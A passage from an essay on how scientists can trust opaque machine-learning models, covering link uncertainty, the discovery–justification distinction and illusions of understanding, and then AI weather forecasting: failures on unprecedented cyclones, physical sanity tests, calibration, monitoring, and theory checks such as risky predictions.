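Emily Sullivan's idea of link uncertainty concerns the evidence connecting a model to its subject. One example in Sullivan's *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) is a network that identifies skin cancer from photographs. Dermatologists already have good evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help them understand the disease even though they can't follow its calculations. A network that claimed to detect people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces would have much weaker support, even with a high score, because it might be responding to grooming or pose. Researchers who can't follow a network's calculations can still study the link by other means, though this helps less when the network has found a connection that nobody suspected.

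Eamon Duede points out in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that scientists often use an opaque model only to find an idea, which they then justify independently. In one example, a network predicted one property of mathematical knots from others. Mathematicians worked out which inputs mattered most, guessed a formula and proved a theorem. The proof doesn't rely on the network, so it isn't weakened by the network's opacity.

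Mizrahi argues in *AI4Science and the Context Distinction* that scientists should use black boxes to generate ideas but never to justify them. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a dream about a snake biting its tail. The dream was not evidence for the structure, and Mizrahi thinks a black box's output isn't evidence either. Unlike dreams, however, some predictors have a measured record of success. Mizrahi accepts that an idea's origin can help justify it if that origin is a reliable method, so the disagreement is about whether a good record is enough to make a method reliable when nobody can follow how it works.

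### Explanations that mislead

Readable output can also mislead scientists. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warn that AI could leave scientists producing more while understanding less. They describe three illusions. Scientists may think they understand something more deeply than they do. They may think they are considering every testable hypothesis when they are considering only those AI tools can test. They may also think a tool is neutral, although it reflects the choices of the people who built it and collected its data.

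A clear explanation can encourage the first illusion more than a page of unexplained numbers would, because reading it feels like understanding. For example, the best-fitting formula for how gold absorbs neutrons was readable but included a resonance that was not in the data. Human explanations can mislead in the same way, as Farr's did, so this is a reason to test explanations rather than to prefer black boxes.

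AI might also produce correct theories that are too complicated for anyone to follow. Jeannot (2026), in *The Industrialization of Research*, compares this to chess, where grandmasters trust a program's move because the program wins, even when they can't say why the move is good. Jeannot fears that scientists could no longer argue about such theories, extend them or tell where they fail. Shalyt and colleagues suggest, by contrast, that insisting on human understanding might slow progress if AI systems develop new mathematics and share it among themselves.

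An explicit theory would still have an advantage over a black box, because another program could check its reasoning. Mathematicians accept the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ, although its proof has too many cases to check by hand and a computer had to check them. A program can confirm that a theory's conclusions follow from its premises, but finding out whether the premises are true of nature still takes observation.

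### Forecasts that meet the weather every day

Mizrahi's rule is hard to apply to weather forecasting, because officials have to decide whether to evacuate a city before anyone can test the forecast. But few predictors are tested as much as weather forecasting systems. Brightband's *Operational WeatherBench*, for example, ranks AI and physics-based forecasts daily.

A physics-based forecast divides the atmosphere into a grid and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate what happens next. A typical AI model learns from about 40 years of past weather to predict the state of the atmosphere 6 to 24 hours ahead, then uses each prediction as the input for the next. It contains no equations of motion, but its usual training set, ERA5, comes from a physics model that forecasters continually corrected with observations. The starting point for each new forecast normally comes from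 a similar process, although the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts is now trying out AI forecasts made directly from observations, according to its *From observations to forecasts* (2026).

AI models now lead on most standard measures. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (Alet, Andersson et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind's WeatherNext Cyclones, which produces an ensemble of 50 or more possible forecasts at a time. Five days ahead, the average of its predicted positions for a cyclone was off by 230 km, compared with 370 km for ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. It also predicted wind strength better than a specialized US hurricane model. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reported in September that DeepMind's model had been the most accurate for hurricane tracks so far that year, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center's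 official forecasts.

AI models do better than physics-based ones on some forecasts and worse on others. ECMWF found that its first AI ensemble was better than its physics-based one at predicting temperature near the ground but worse at predicting wind speed. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) tested a related DeepMind model, FGN, on cyclones from 2025. FGN located about 90 percent of them better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did, but tended to underestimate their strongest winds. *AI 기상예측 모델, 슈퍼컴퓨터 예보를 넘어섰나* (Jason Lee, 2026) reports a May 2026 study which found that ECMWF's physics model consistently beat three earlier AI models at predicting record-breaking heat, cold and wind.

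### Hiding the strongest cyclones

Record-breaking weather matters to the dispute because a predictor may have no similar examples to learn from. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) created this situation in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by training the AI model FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, after removing every moment when the lowest sea-level pressure in the tropics was below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger cyclone, so this removed roughly Categories 3 to 5, the strongest three. For comparison, they trained other versions on all the data and on a set cut by the same amount that kept the strong cyclones. They trained five networks on each set.

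They then tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose pressure fell below 970 hPa. Almost all the forecasts from networks that had trained on strong cyclones reached that level, about a day late. Every forecast from the networks that had not showed Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure still above 980 hPa after five days. Forecasts for the other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started from a cyclone already stronger than any in the training data, the network predicted that it would weaken toward the strengths in that data.

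The usual scores did not show this problem, because all the versions did about equally well on global weather, on weaker cyclones and on the paths of the strong ones. The networks trained without strong cyclones predicted a moderate storm in the right place when a devastating one was coming.

Removing strong cyclones from only the western Pacific or only the North Atlantic did much less damage. The networks could apply some of what they had learned from one ocean to the other. They could not apply what they had learned from strong storms outside the tropics, even though those storms remained in the training data and often had equally low pressure. Those storms draw their energy from temperature differences between air masses, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from condensing water vapour. The networks apparently benefited from training on storms that work in the same way as the missing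 ones and are about as strong.

Alet and colleagues say their results challenge the view that machine learning does badly on extreme events. They trained WeatherNext Cyclones partly on a database of nearly 5,000 observed cyclones, which gave it many more examples of strong ones. Their results are good evidence that AI can predict rare storms, but they don't show that it can predict storms stronger than any in its training data. Sun and colleagues tested that, though with one older model.

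### Signs of physics in the networks

Other experiments suggest that weather networks do more than memorize past weather. In *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, Hakim and Masanam (2023) gave the AI model Pangu-Weather situations unlike any in its training data. They held the atmosphere at its average state for the season, which never occurs in reality, then added a local disturbance. They expected the network to change the weather everywhere at once, and nothing in its training prevented it from doing so.

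The disturbances spread at realistic speeds. In one test, researchers lowered the pressure in one region while leaving the air still. The wind first blew toward the low pressure, then, over about six hours, turned to blow around it, as it should on a rotating planet. In another, they placed weak low-pressure areas over the tropical Atlantic, and those deeper than about 5 hPa grew into hurricanes. When they removed all the moisture from the air, a disturbance that would otherwise have become a hurricane died out.

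Hakim and Masanam did not run the same experiments on a physics model, so they could only confirm that the results looked right. Their findings are compatible with those of Sun and colleagues. Pangu-Weather had trained on strong hurricanes, and Hakim and Masanam's tests combined familiar forces in new ways but did not require a storm of unprecedented strength. A network could handle these combinations and still fail beyond the range of its data.

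Accuracy and realistic physics can also conflict, as they did in the orbit networks. In the real atmosphere, tiny disturbances grow extremely fast (the butterfly effect), and calculating the weather backwards with physical equations soon fails. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict past weather from present weather. It had useful skill up to 6.5 days back, and a matching forecasting network did up to 9.1 days ahead, but neither showed the butterfly effect.

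One proposed explanation for why small disturbances grow too slowly in AI weather models is that the training data leave out small, fast processes. The networks would then learn the average effect of these processes on large weather systems, but not how they magnify errors. Comparing versions of Pangu-Weather with different time steps supports this. With 24-hour steps, its forecasts were useful for 9.3 days, but small disturbances grew slowly. With one-hour steps, the disturbances grew much more realistically, but the forecasts were useful for only 2 days. The one-hour version also has to run 24 times as often, which gives its own errors more chances to build up. The 24-hour version is better for forecasting, but it could mislead a scientist studying how far ahead the weather can be predicted.

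### Checks for a predictor

Held-out accuracy is most informative when the withheld cases differ from the training data in the way future cases will. For weather, that means testing on later years and on the rare events that matter most. Developers should also report scores for those events separately, since FourCastNet's failure on strong cyclones did not show in the global averages.

*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often things happen. Of the storms given a 30 percent chance of strengthening rapidly, about 30 percent should do so. Alet and colleagues found that WeatherNext Cyclones was close to calibrated. Estimating the risk of rare events also requires a large ensemble of forecasts. If protecting a building costs a thousandth of the damage it would prevent, protection is worthwhile whenever the risk exceeds 0.1 percent. Simply counting how many of 50 forecasts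 show an event can't represent a risk between 0 and 2 percent, but counting across 1,000 forecasts can. For decisions of this kind, 1,000 forecasts made seven days ahead were worth more than 50 made five days ahead.

Calibration on past cases may not hold under new conditions, so a predictor in use also needs *monitoring*. ECMWF's first operational AI model began to predict patches of rain far from any real weather system, a fault that ECMWF (2026) calls "Rain Pox" in its slides. The centre had updated its physics model, which changed the soil-moisture values that the AI model received. Rain makes soil wet, but the network had also learned to predict rain from wet soil. The developers corrected the inputs and retrained the network with less emphasis on soil moisture. Before the next major physics-model update, they found that the current AI ensemble did worse on the new data, and ECMWF replaced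 both models on the same day in May 2026.

A second method that fails in different ways makes monitoring easier, because large disagreements between the two show which predictions to check. Combining methods can also improve the forecast. Adding WeatherNext Cyclones to the hurricane center's existing combination of models reduced track errors by 28 percent on average. At long range, the expanded combination predicted wind strength better than WeatherNext Cyclones alone, so the physics models still helped.

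### Checks for a theory

When a theory is explicit, a person or program can check by *derivation* that its claimed consequences follow from it. This can expose an error before anyone collects data. For example, the cubic pendulum formula gave a large sideways force for a pendulum balanced upright, where the force should be zero.

*Consistency* with established results is another check, and it works on predictors too. In a tropical cyclone, above the layer of air slowed by the surface, the inward push from the pressure difference roughly balances the effects of the wind's curved path and the Earth's rotation:

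g × (slope of a pressure surface) = V²/r + fV

Here *V* is the wind speed, *r* the distance from the centre, *g* the acceleration due to gravity, and *f* a number that depends on latitude. A pressure surface joins points in the air with equal pressure. At 20 degrees latitude, a wind of 50 metres per second 50 km from the centre requires this surface to rise about 5 metres for every kilometre outward. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's forecasts broke the rule within about 200 km of the centre, even when the network had trained on strong cyclones and predicted their strength fairly well. Checking the forecasts against theory revealed a fault that the scores did not show. But established theory can be wrong, so a conflict with it is a reason to investigate a new theory, but not always to reject it.

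The most demanding check on a theory is a risky prediction, one that would probably fail if the theory were false. In 1846, Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's laws and irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate the position of an unknown planet. Astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position. A random guess along the planets' path through the sky would come that close about once in 180 attempts.

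Le Verrier later used the same reasoning on irregularities in Mercury's orbit and predicted another planet, Vulcan, close to the Sun. Astronomers searched for decades and never found it. In 1915 Albert Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for Mercury's orbit without an extra planet.
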